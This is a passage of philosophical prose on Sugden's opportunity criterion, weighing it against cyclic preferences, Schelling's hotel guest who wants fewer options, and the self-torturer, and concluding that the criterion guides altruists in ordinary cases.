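In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), Sugden proposes a standard that doesn't depend on what people prefer. Under this standard, we should try to enlarge people's opportunities, so that they can get whatever they turn out to want. A voucher that Leo could exchange for any one of the three presents would give him more opportunities than any of the presents itself, and a voucher that he could also spend on a weekend in Lisbon would give him still more.

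Leo's cycle doesn't affect these comparisons. One set of options is larger than another if it includes everything in the other and something more, and this relation is always transitive. But many sets can't be compared this way because neither includes the other. If Ruth could give Leo either a choice between the membership and the tickets or a choice between the coffee machine and a bicycle, she would have to ask which of these things matter more to him, and his preferences might again be inconsistent.

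People also sometimes want fewer opportunities. Schelling's hotel guest asks for a room without a television because he knows he would watch it. A defender of Sugden's standard could reply that the guest has more opportunities if the hotel offers both kinds of room, and that he uses one of them by asking for the room without a television. This reply works for deciding what the hotel should offer, but it is less helpful if the guest changes his mind at midnight and a friend has to decide whether to lend him a laptop.

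A more serious objection is that an extra opportunity can make people worse off by their own standards. Every offer the shopkeeper makes to Leo gives him a new option, and so does every offer to the self-torturer. If we judge the offers only by the options they add, we can't object to any of them, even though Leo ends up paying for what he already had and the self-torturer ends up in agony.

Still, Sugden's standard gives an altruist something definite to do in many ordinary cases. Ruth can give Leo the voucher without knowing which present is best for him, or whether there is a best one. Leo can also try to enlarge his own opportunities, by saving money or keeping his evenings free, but eventually he has to spend the voucher on something.
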